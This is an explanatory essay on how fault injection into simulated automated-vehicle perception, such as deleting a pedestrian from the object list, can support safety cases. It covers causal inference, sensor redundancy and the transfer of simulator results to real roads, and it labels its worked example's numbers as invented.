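# Simulated perception failures as evidence in safety arguments for autonomous vehicles

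## From a perception failure in a simulator to a claim about a real vehicle

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Its perception component turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) into a description of the road and the objects on it. When that description is wrong, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily or fail to brake for a person. Engineers often study this in simulators, where they can deliberately make perception fail thousands of times and count how often the simulated vehicle then crashes.

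A count of perception failures in a simulator describes only what happened in the simulator, but developers and regulators want to know about vehicles on roads. Applying the count to real vehicles requires several further assumptions, any of which can be false even if the experiment was flawless.

### From the sensors to the brakes

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual modular design of an automated driving system. Perception identifies objects and road structures, and localization estimates the vehicle's position and state. The planner then picks a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, braking and acceleration. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives a rate of 60 to 100 cycles a second for production systems.

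In *EMPERROR* (2024), a study that generates plausible perception errors to stress planners, the planner receives an object list and a map of the static scene, but no images. The object list contains a three-dimensional box for each detected object. If perception leaves a person off the list, the planner computes its path as though the road there were empty. Planners normally take their input as correct, as *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) points out, although no real perception system produces noise-free output.

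Not every ADS has such a boundary. End-to-end designs replace some or all of the chain with a learned mapping from sensor data to driving commands, so there may be no object list to inspect or corrupt.

The running example is a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and crosses in front of an automated car. She is in plain view of the sensors but disappears from the object list for one second. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres in that time. Whether it hits her depends on when that second falls, how hard the car can brake afterwards, and how the planner handles a pedestrian who has just disappeared from the list.

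### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failure, error and fault, words that people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

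Dirt on the camera lens is a fault. The smudged image causes the detection software to compute too low a score for a pedestrian, and that wrong internal value is an error. Perception fails when the pedestrian drops out of the object list. More generally, a perception failure is any difference between perception's output and the actual scene. The software may miss an object, detect one that isn't there, detect one late or put one in the wrong place.

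The rate of faults is a poor guide to the rate of crashes, because faults often do not lead to failures. A fault can lie dormant, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the system's output. Jha and colleagues made 5,000 random fault injections into two industrial driving systems over several weeks and produced no safety hazards. They give three reasons: the software recomputes its state so often that a momentary corruption has little time to affect the brakes, filtering and smoothing absorb much of what remains, and in many traffic scenes a brief mistake does no harm because nothing is in the way.

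In the same taxonomy, the failure of one component is a fault for the next. The missing pedestrian is a failure of perception and an external fault for the planner. This is why engineers speak of "fault injection" even when what they insert is itself a perception failure.

### Three places to inject

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault or a wrong output into a system to observe the consequences. For perception, there are three places to do this.

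The first is the raw sensor data. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an early tool of this kind, intercepts the camera image between the simulator and the driving software and alters it to imitate a sensor fault. *FaultGene* (2026) adds delays to the sensor streams' timestamps and perturbs the sensors' position and orientation settings to imitate a misaligned mounting. In the running example, an engineer would smear the simulated lens and check whether the pedestrian disappears from the list. If she doesn't disappear, the engineer has learned something about perception but nothing about how a one-second gap affects the car.

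A second option is to introduce faults inside the perception software or the computer it runs on. AVFI adds noise to the parameters of the neural network. *FaultGene* flips single bits in the registers of the main and graphics processors and lets the wrong values spread through later calculations. Here too, the engineer controls the fault but only finds out afterwards what failure, if any, it causes.

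Engineers can avoid simulating sensor physics and a detection network by injecting the failure directly into the object list, for example by deleting the pedestrian for exactly one second. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) do this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their set-up takes the true positions of the surrounding vehicles from the simulator, filters out those the car could not have seen, distorts the rest and passes the result to the control software. It offers six distortions: objects shifted along their path, objects rotated to the wrong angle, phantom objects, missed objects, a blind region, and late information. A related technique uses a perception error model, a statistical model that turns true object lists into the faulty lists a perception system would report. *PEM* (2023) recommends it because it requires far fewer resources than synthetic sensor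 signals. Where there was no object list to edit, researchers working on *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) imitated a missed detection by recording what the learned driving software does on an empty road and replaying those actions in a scene with an obstacle.

One good reason to work at the object list is that a single experiment can cover a dirty lens, a flipped bit and a badly trained detector, since all three can produce the same gap in the list. The experiment also still applies after the developer changes the camera. However, it provides no information about how often the gap occurs or when, because the engineer put it there. Dirt might hide everything on the left for ten minutes, while a detector that is weak in poor light will lose people at dusk in particular, when other road users also see badly. A clean one-second deletion at a random moment does not closely resemble either failure.

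### Why a simulator, and why a closed loop

It would be unacceptable to delete pedestrians from the object list of a real car in traffic, as Nascimento and colleagues note when they explain their method. Waiting for the failure to occur by itself is also impractical. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, showing with statistical confidence that an ADS has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and a software change can require fresh evidence. Road testing also exposes bystanders to the failures that engineers are trying to find. In a simulator, engineers can stage the rare dangerous moment at will, repeat it, and run many copies in parallel.

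The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the engineer instead deletes the pedestrian from a recorded drive, the planner computes a different speed, but the recorded car still brakes as it did on the day, so no crash can follow. In a closed loop, the car keeps its speed and gets closer to the pedestrian. When the pedestrian returns to the list of detected objects, the car has less road left to stop in, and a crash is possible.

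A closed loop also lets testers compare the same crossing with and without the gap. If the crash rate differs across enough pairs of runs, the gap caused the difference, at least in that simulator. One pair may not be enough, because simulators are not always deterministic and repeated runs of one scenario can have different outcomes.

### What a safety case is

A developer who wants to put an autonomous vehicle on public roads has to persuade somebody else that it is safe enough, commonly with a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) identifies the parts of a safety case: a claim that the system is sufficiently safe, an argument for the claim, evidence that supports the argument, and a context in which all of it holds. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes the phrase "a reasoned and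 compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" from the standard for one widespread notation. In practice, the people who write a safety case split the top claim into smaller ones, and split those again, until each is small enough for a test result or a review report to support it.

In the running example, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds for which its developer designed it. One claim underneath would be that the car copes with short gaps in the detection of pedestrians, and the evidence would be a simulation campaign with injected gaps. The argument connects that campaign to real gaps in real traffic, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Loba and colleagues complain that manufacturers' public safety reports frequently lack a coherent line of argument, or only imply one. They hold that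 collecting the evidence from development in one place is no longer enough for automated vehicles. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international regulation now also requires a safety argumentation before type approval.

Loba and colleagues also adopt from earlier work a distinction between a risk argument, which explains how the developer has reduced the risk, and a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust the elements of the risk argument. This distinction suits simulation well. A crash count from a simulator belongs in the risk argument, but it has no weight as evidence without reasons to trust the simulator, which belong in the confidence argument.

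"Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, not free of crashes. The standards define a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and no simulator outputs a judgment of whether a risk is acceptable in that sense.

### Broken, or working and not good enough

Two international standards divide the causes of a perception failure between them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunctions include random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake. The standard assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

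A detector can run exactly as its developers built it, on working hardware, and still miss a person in a dark coat. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers such failures and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. In its terms, a triggering condition (dusk and a dark coat) activates a functional insufficiency (the detector's weakness with low contrast). The component then produces an output insufficiency (no pedestrian in the list), which alone or together with others can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes.

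Both standards are under revision. The *Road vehicles* entry on the site of DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the SOTIF revision to October 2025, and the software part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* has reached the enquiry stage as a draft third edition. The division of labour described here applies to the editions in force.

The two kinds of cause look identical in the object list, so a deleted pedestrian doesn't show which standard applies. But estimating how often the gap will occur requires different data for each. One estimate uses the failure rates of hardware parts, and the other uses the frequency of dusk and dark coats in the ODD together with the detector's record under those conditions. The gap's duration is also a clue. At 60 to 100 cycles a second, a one-second gap means 60 to 100 misses in a row. A single flipped bit is unlikely to cause that,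 but a detector with a persistent weakness could easily do so when it sees the same coat in frame after frame. The SOTIF side is therefore probably more important for the running example, though a loose sensor cable would also explain the gap.

### The inference in four steps

With these pieces in place, the reasoning that leads from a simulated perception failure to a claim about a real vehicle comes to this:

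1. The injected failure raises the number of crashes in the simulator, by some measured amount.
2. Real perception fails in that way.
3. The effect is similar on the road.
4. The resulting risk is acceptable.

Fault injection is good at the first step, measuring a failure's effect in simulation, because the engineer sets the failure and holds the rest of the scenario fixed. Nascimento and colleagues used it on vehicles at a simulated intersection without traffic lights and found that missed detections significantly raised the odds of a collision. The finding holds for that intersection and control software.

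Such an experiment provides no evidence for the second step. Someone has to examine the output of the actual perception system to find out whether it loses pedestrians for a second at a time, how often, and under what conditions. Those findings may no longer apply after the detector is updated. Detection errors are specific to the network's design and trained parameters, as *EMPERROR* notes, and they depend on the arrangement of the scene, so a new version may fail at different moments.

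The third step depends on the accuracy of the simulator, whose brakes, tyres and pedestrians are all models. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two effects of the mismatch with reality, known as the reality gap. It can produce false confidence when simulated conditions are easier than real ones, or false alarms when the simulator's own flaws lead engineers to spend time on crashes that would not happen. False confidence is worse for a safety case, because the result a developer would most like to report is that the car stopped in time despite the injected one-second gap. If the simulated road had slightly too much grip, that result is worthless, and the count of zero crashes would not reveal the error.

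The fourth step needs a number from each of the other three. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the safety case must combine how often the gap occurs, how much it raises the chance of a collision on the road, and how badly the collision hurts the pedestrian. It must then compare the result with an acceptance criterion set independently, for instance from accident statistics. A failure that doubles the crash rate in the simulator may be tolerable, and one that adds a hundredth may be intolerable, if the first happens once in the life of a fleet and the second happens at every crossing after dark.

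## What makes a component failure a cause of system-level risk

A perception failure matters to a safety case only to the extent that it raises the chance of a crash. Counting the crashes that accompany failures does not measure this effect, because failures and crashes can occur together without one causing the other. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, has a notation that distinguishes causation from co-occurrence, and this notation closely fits fault injection.

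### Setting a variable and observing it

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes a system as a set of functions, each of which determines one variable from some of the others. The intervention do(x) deletes the function that determines the variable X, sets X to the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y in the altered system. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to be x, for whatever reason.

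The causal effect of a perception failure on crashes is the difference between two interventions:

P(crash | do(failure)) − P(crash | do(no failure))

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same quantity, the average causal effect, to answer questions such as whether a vehicle to the left of the automated car makes a collision more likely.

A simulator can carry out do(failure) almost literally. Normally the light, the pedestrian's coat and the detector's weaknesses determine whether she is on the object list. Once the engineer deletes her from the list, these factors no longer affect whether she is on it, so they cannot explain a difference in crashes between runs with her on the list and runs without her. The deletion must change nothing else, though. If the injection tool also slows the planner by a tenth of a second, the experiment measures the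 combined effect of the missing entry and the delay. For do(no failure), the engineer must force the list to be correct, because a simulated detector left alone will sometimes fail.

On the road, no experimenter controls when perception fails, so a failure and a crash can have a common cause, called a confounder. Darkness, for example, makes a detector miss people, but it also makes crashes more likely because drivers and pedestrians see less. Road data would therefore show more crashes in encounters with a perception failure even if the failures did no harm.

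Confounding can reverse the sign of an effect. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) construct an example with a camera-based detector, the weather and the brightness of the object. Sunshine makes objects bright and also makes detection easier in other ways. The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall but only 4.8% of bright ones, so brightness appears to help. However, setting brightness to high in all weathers raises the miss rate to about 5.9%. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened every image would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas shifting images towards medium brightness, as the intervention analysis recommends, would lower it to 5.39%. These differences are small, and Gansch and colleagues invented the numbers.

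Analysts can correct for a confounder they have recorded. They compare encounters with and without the failure separately in darkness and in daylight, then average the two differences, weighting each by how often that condition occurs. This works only if they have recorded every common cause that matters. They cannot check this from the data alone because, as Pearl and Bareinboim stress, causal assumptions do not follow from observational data. Failures are also hard to count in road logs because the car's own object list does not contain the pedestrian it missed, so someone has to find the failure another way first.

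### Can it, by how much, and how often

"Missed pedestrians cause crashes" can mean three different things, and people often offer evidence for one as though it supported another.

In the weakest sense, a perception failure causes system-level risk if a missed detection can cause a crash. One pair of simulator runs is enough to show this, provided the runs are identical except for the missed detection and only the run with it ends in a crash. Designers can learn from such a pair what to fix, but not how large the risk is. Failing to find a pair is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have overlooked it.

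A stronger reading specifies how much the miss raises the probability of a crash, averaged over a stated set of scenarios. Suppose the simulated car hits the pedestrian in 12% of crossings with a one-second gap and in 0.2% without one. (These numbers, like all the others for the running example, are invented.) The effect is 0.12 − 0.002 = 0.118. But the average effect could be zero even if the miss causes crashes in some crossings, because it might prevent crashes in others, for instance by keeping the car from braking in front of a tailgating lorry.

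What a safety case needs is the risk that the failure adds in service:

extra crashes per km = encounters per km × failures per encounter × effect

Suppose the car meets a crossing pedestrian once every two kilometres, or 0.5 times per km, and the one-second perception gap occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If the gap raises the probability of a crash by 0.118, it causes 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.118 = 0.0000059 extra crashes per km, or about 5.9 per million km.

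Fault injection estimates only the last factor, 0.118. A hundredfold error in the failure rate causes a hundredfold error in the result, no matter how many simulator runs were used to estimate that factor.

With the invented numbers, the car would have 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 crashes per km even with perfect perception, or 1,000 per million km. That rate is too high for a car to be released, but the example shows why frequency matters. The gap makes a crash sixty times as likely, yet it accounts for only about 0.6% of all crashes because it is so rare. A developer who saw only the factor of sixty would work on the gap instead of the causes of most crashes.

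*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) uses a formula of the same form. The framework underpinned the approval of BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For short-lived hazards, the formula multiplies the rate of the scenario by the probabilities that the car behaves hazardously in it, that this behaviour leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. In a worked example with illustrative numbers, another vehicle partly blocks the lane 0.02 times an hour, and simulation gives a probability of 0.000056 that someone is then severely or fatally injured. The result is 1.1 such events per million hours. The illustrative figure for human drivers is 0.15 per million hours across all scenarios, so the example design needs more work.

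Multiplying averages gives the right risk only if the factors do not vary together. Suppose a tenth of pedestrian encounters take place in the dark, and the effect of a gap is 0.28 in the dark and 0.10 in daylight. The average over all encounters is still 0.118. If the perception system misses pedestrians only in the dark, in 1 out of 1,000 dark encounters, the average failure rate is also still 1 in 10,000. But the added risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.28 per km, or 14 crashes per million km. Multiplying the averages gives 5.9, which is too low by more than half even though each average is correct.

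Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections coincide with long stopping distances. To account for this, they suggest splitting the scenario into sub-scenarios and adding up the risks, choosing pessimistic values, or building a more detailed model.

### One name for many different failures

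The formula also assumes that "failure" means the same thing in the simulator and in the count of failures per encounter. Medical statisticians face this problem with body mass index. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats an intervention on a person's body mass index as ill-defined unless the method is specified, because diet, exercise and surgery all lower the index but can affect life span quite differently.

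The term "missed detection" is just as imprecise. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, keeps its speed during the gap, and brakes at 7 m/s² the instant the pedestrian returns to the list, it needs about 14 metres to stop. Werling and colleagues use that deceleration in their example, with a standard formula for impact speed, √(v² − 2ad), where v is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the distance left for braking.

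| Gap in the object list | Distance left when it ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second, starting 60 m away | 46 m | stops in time |
| 0.5 seconds, starting 25 m away | 18 m | stops in time |
| 1 second, starting 25 m away | 11 m | hits her at about 22 km/h |
| 1 second, starting 20 m away | 6 m | hits her at about 37 km/h |

All four rows describe missed detections of the same pedestrian. The cause of a missed detection also matters, because the same fault can produce other failures. An overloaded computer that fails to detect the pedestrian may also delay the planner, and mud on a lens may hide the cyclist behind her.

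When an experiment combines several versions of an intervention, its result is an average over them. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) concludes that the estimate applies only to settings in which the versions occur in the same proportions. A simulation campaign that starts detection gaps at random distances will include many harmless ones. A detector whose real gaps cluster at short range, perhaps because a person close to the car no longer fits in the image, will therefore do worse than the campaign's results indicate.

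*Regression and Causality* (2020) says that clinical trials suffer less from this because a trial's protocol should specify exactly how to carry out the treatment. An injection campaign can have a protocol too. For a missed pedestrian, it would state when the detection gap starts, how long it lasts, how far away the pedestrian is, what else disappears, and whether the tracking software still keeps a track of the pedestrian. The engineers who count failures in real perception data must then use the same definitions. If they count every single-frame flicker as a miss, but the simulator injects only one-second gaps at close range, multiplying the failure count by the simulation result gives a meaningless number.

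### Redundancy, and causes that sensors share

The failure considered so far is a gap in the finished object list. Most designs combine data from several sensors before producing that list, a step known as sensor fusion. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the lidar can still detect them and the pedestrian can still appear on the list. The camera's failure is then masked and has no effect on crashes.

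*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that a sensing failure without any impact on safety should not count as a failure. Under that definition, whether an object missed by the camera counts as a failure depends on whether the lidar is working. It seems better to record the miss as a failure that currently has no effect. This also has a practical benefit, because fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar faults. A car might drive for weeks with a degraded camera, and a lidar fault would then do far more harm than tests on an intact car had indicated.

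How much redundancy helps depends on how often the sensors fail together. Werling and colleagues consider a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect her. In 1,000 hypothetical test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Adding one failure to each count and two to the number of trials gives cautious estimates of the miss probabilities: 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Supporting that figure by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a single failure, so if failures are independent, the redundant design cuts the testing about a hundredfold.

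The entire reduction in test driving depends on sensor errors being independent. Without further assumptions, the safety target in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) would require more than a billion hours of test driving. The paper avoids this by assuming that different sensing systems err approximately independently, but it also acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar. Werling and colleagues add that radar and lidar software can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background.

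A shared cause can make two sensors miss the same person more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But suppose they miss people only in fog, a tenth of encounters happen in fog, and each sensor misses 1 person in 10 there. Even if their misses are independent within the fog, both miss the same person once in 1,000 encounters, which is ten times as often, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.09.

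*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between the errors of neural networks that classify small images. Networks with different architectures, separate training data and separate starting weights still had a correlation of nearly 0.60. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 1 person in 100 would both miss the same person about 6 times in 1,000, so the second detector would add rather little. Training the networks to disagree removed the correlation in some trials but made each network less accurate. Giving them different views of a three-dimensional object, a simplified version of using different sensors, worked better but did not make their errors independent. The tests used academic image sets of handwritten characters and everyday objects, so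 the 0.60 figure does not estimate the correlation for a current camera and radar pair, but the result does put the burden of proof on a developer who claims independence.

Injecting a fault into one sensor leaves out any shared cause that would also affect the others. When an engineer makes the simulated camera miss a pedestrian, no fog appears, and the lidar still misses its usual 1 in 100. In the invented case, real camera misses happen only in fog, when the lidar misses 1 in 10. The experiment correctly shows what a camera miss does by itself, but to learn how often the car misses the pedestrian altogether, the engineer has to inject the fog or the joint misses it produces. Few tools do this. Possenti and colleagues find that existing tools treat combinations of faults only marginally.

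### Fault trees and causal Bayesian networks

Safety engineers have long drawn failure logic as a fault tree. The unwanted event sits at the top, connected through "and" and "or" gates to basic events such as a broken part. Each basic event is either true or false and has a probability, and the usual calculation treats the basic events as independent. If two redundant sensors are joined by an "and" gate, the calculation multiplies their failure probabilities, which is wrong in fog because fog can impair both sensors at once.

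A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Variables can have more than two values, such as no, partial or heavy occlusion, and one cause can affect several branches of the diagram. To compute the effect of an intervention, the analyst removes the arrows pointing into the chosen variable and fixes its value.

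Gansch and colleagues modelled the same perception system, which fuses detections from two sensors, as a fault tree and as a network. Sensor 1 has difficulty with small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic and distance. In the fault tree, these four conditions are unrelated. In the network, dense traffic also hides objects, so a single cause affects both sensors.

The two models give very different estimates of how much dense traffic and distance contribute to missed objects. Engineers often rank causes by the factor by which the probability of the top event would fall if a cause never occurred. In the fault tree, the system can miss an object only when traffic is dense and the object is far away, so removing either condition cuts the probability of a miss to zero, and the factor is infinite. In the network, the miss rate falls by a factor of 3.6 without dense traffic and 2.3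 without distant objects. Part of the difference comes from the gates, because a sensor can occasionally fail in good conditions in the network but not in the tree.

For networks, Gansch and colleagues propose several measures of causal influence:

- The relative causal effect divides the miss probability under do(condition) by the probability under do(reference condition). Dense traffic scores 9.6 against light traffic, and heavy occlusion scores 4.0 against none.
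- The interventional risk reduction worth also takes account of how common a condition is. It divides the present miss probability by the one that would result from setting the condition to its reference value. For occlusion it is 1.97. The same ratio computed from plain correlation is 2.49, which overstates the benefit of removing occlusion, because unobstructed views tend to come with light traffic and large objects.
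- Joint interventions look for bad combinations. Heavy occlusion together with dense traffic makes a miss 32 times as likely as the reference conditions do, since the pair defeats both sensors.
- Path-specific effects divide an influence among its routes. About 82% of the effect of dense traffic runs directly through sensor 2 and 2% through occlusion and sensor 1. The remainder arises only when both routes are active.

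Fault trees still have one advantage. If their basic events are independent, there is no confounding, so an analyst can read the tree's ordinary conditional probabilities as causal effects. That may be good enough for hardware with well-separated parts. Werling and colleagues also find fault trees useful early in development but too coarse later, mainly because they use true-or-false variables and handle common causes poorly.

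However, the method's results depend on the network having the right arrows. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the tables from data. If an expert omits the arrow from traffic to occlusion, the result is wrong and nothing flags the error. They did not test the method on a real system. The two-sensor example uses invented data, and they name validation with real data as the next step.

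### When the planner matters more than perception

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same multiplication applies to a whole vehicle. In its model, a simulated car moves at random between eight states: at an intersection or between intersections, faster or slower than 15 m/s, and with or without a hazard that requires braking. Perception either detects each hazard at once or misses it for a while. The planner, which includes any safety monitors, can fail whether or not perception has detected the hazard, and the run ends at the first accident. The rates of movement between states come from recordings of human drivers.

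The study that combines perception and planner failures varied three quantities. Perception overlooked between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million hazards. The planner's failure rate ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ after a late detection, and was either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ after a timely one. The ten experiments fell into two groups, with almost identical curves within each group. The groups differed only in the planner's failure rate after timely detection, and the other two rates made almost no difference to the curves.

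The chosen parameters nearly guarantee that accidents involving a perception failure are rare compared with those that follow timely detection. An accident of the first kind requires perception to overlook a hazard and the planner then to fail. In one experiment, the probability of both is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, while the planner's failure rate after timely detection is 10⁻⁵. In all ten experiments, the perception route contributes at most about a hundredth as much as the other. Popov and colleagues also attribute this to their choice of parameters. If perception overlooked 1 hazard in 100 and the rest stayed the same, the two routes would be about equally important. Popov and colleagues call even 1 in 1,000 probably very optimistic by the standard of image classification benchmarks, although a car has many frames in which to notice a hazard and a benchmark usually offers one image.

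Another assumption in that study is that no accident can happen until the perception system detects the hazard. This assumption matters more for the pedestrian because it excludes the case in which the car reaches her while she is still undetected. The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles.

With other settings, perception matters a great deal. In a separate study, Popov and colleagues made the planner perfect whenever detection was timely, so every accident began with an overlooked hazard. Raising the share of overlooked hazards from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 then raised the probability of an accident about tenfold, to roughly 0.1% for a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving. An equally unreliable perception system did more harm between intersections at high speed and at intersections at low speed.

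Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the decisive rates, such as how often a detected hazard still ends in an accident, may be impossible to measure accurately, so they varied them. Their result therefore supports the claim that a developer gains more from a better planner if perception overlooks very few hazards and overlooking one is not immediately fatal. Determining whether a particular car meets those conditions requires evidence about its own perception and planner, which the model does not provide.

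## When an effect measured in a simulator holds on the road

In the running example, a one-second gap in the object list raises the probability that the simulated car hits the pedestrian from 0.002 to 0.12. Both numbers depend on which scenarios the engineers chose and on how the simulator models brakes, tyres and people, all of which differ on a real road. Some differences don't change the effect, a calculation can correct for others, and a few make the simulated result useless.

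### Internal and external validity

An experiment has internal validity if it correctly identifies cause and effect under the conditions of the study. It has external validity if the result also holds under other conditions. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the literature on experimental design.

A simulation campaign can have nearly perfect internal validity. The engineer sets the failure, so there is no confounding. The program code contains the complete causal structure, so anyone who can read it can list every variable that affects the brakes. But the results are certain only for the simulator. If the simulated tyres have too much grip, the engineer learns the exact effect of a perception gap on a car with too much grip, which may differ from the effect on a real car.

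In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) give a sufficient condition for external validity. They call a simulator interventionally correct if, from the same starting situation and for every possible sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as those of the real process. They explain that observational data, such as logs from ordinary driving, cannot certify a simulator as correct without strong assumptions, for instance that no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Without those assumptions, engineers can use the data only to prove a simulator wrong in particular cases.

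Engineers can use road logs to catch a simulator that is wrong about normal driving, but hardly one that is wrong about rare perception failures. A classic result by the econometrician Charles Manski, which Cornish and colleagues extend to sequences of actions, gives the range of values that fit the data if one assumes nothing about confounding. The logs record the outcomes of encounters in which perception failed. For all the others, nobody knows what a failure would have led to, so the calculation has to allow for anything from no crashes to a crash every time. If perception fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the crash probability under do(failure) can therefore lie practically anywhere between 0 and 1. The same logs narrow the crash probability under do(no failure) to a range only 0.0001 wide.

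A simulator that matches normal driving may still be wrong about failures. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, treats accuracy in the untested condition as a separate assumption that can "fail silently", and considers it suspect when that condition activates different mechanisms from the tested one. A pedestrian who suddenly reappears at close range activates a different mechanism because the car has to brake as hard as it can, which it seldom does in normal driving.

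### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transport applies when researchers can run experiments in one setting, the source, but can only observe another, the target. Engineers are in this position when they can delete pedestrians in a simulator but can only observe real traffic. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average.

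The analyst first draws a causal diagram that holds for both the simulator and the road, then marks each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two by adding a square node with an arrow pointing to it. The marked diagram is called a selection diagram. If the analyst leaves a variable unmarked, they are claiming that the process that determines it works the same way in both settings.

For the pedestrian, a simple diagram has three variables: the light, the perception failure and the crash. Arrows run from the light to the other two and from the failure to the crash. A square could point to any of them:

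- Light: the campaign and the road have different shares of night. Reweighting can correct for this.
- Failure: an engineer causes the gap in the simulator, and the detector causes it on the road. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that such a difference does not matter for the effect, because the experiment overrides whatever normally determines the failure.
- Crash: the same failure in the same light leads to a crash more often in one setting than in the other, for instance because the brakes differ. Reweighting by light cannot correct for this.

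If the light is the only difference that affects the outcome, the crash probability on the road is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target setting, x is the failure, y is the crash, and z is the condition, here day or night. The formula takes the simulated crash probability within each condition and averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common its condition is on the road. Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for about a century, under the name of standardization. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, stress that it is valid only under certain conditions. For the simulator and the road, they are:

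- Each variable has the same direct causes in both settings, although the causes may act with different strength.
- The analyst knows both settings well enough to draw the diagram and to mark every mechanism that may differ.
- Within a given condition z, and with the failure set, the probability of a crash is the same in the simulator as on the road. Variables that make this true form what Pearl and Bareinboim call an S-admissible set.
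- The failure does not itself change z, and someone has measured z in both settings.
- Every condition that occurs on the road also occurs in the campaign. A campaign without fog yields no crash probability for fog.

### Day, night and the right weights

Splitting the campaign's result by light, again with invented numbers, shows the simulated car hitting the pedestrian after a gap in 5% of daytime runs and 40% of night runs. Since 80% of the runs were in daylight, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12. If 70% of the gaps in real perception happen at night, the same runs give a probability of 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.295 that a real gap leads to a crash, which is about two and a half times as high.

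These weights are not the P*(z) of the formula. P*(z) is the share of day and night among all encounters, and with it the formula gives the crash probability that would result if perception failed in every encounter. A safety case needs the risk from the failures that actually occur, added up condition by condition:

added crashes per encounter = Σ P*(z) P*(failure | z) effect(z) = P*(failure) Σ P*(z | failure) effect(z)

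The weights in the last expression, P*(z | failure), are the shares of failures that occur by day and by night. They equal P*(z) only if perception fails at the same rate in both conditions.

| | Crash probability after a gap | Share of campaign runs | Share of real encounters | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.05 | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Night | 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.295 |

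The campaign in the table has exactly the same mix of day and night as real traffic and still gives the wrong answer. If 20% of encounters happen at night but account for 70% of failures, perception must fail about nine times as often per encounter at night as during the day.

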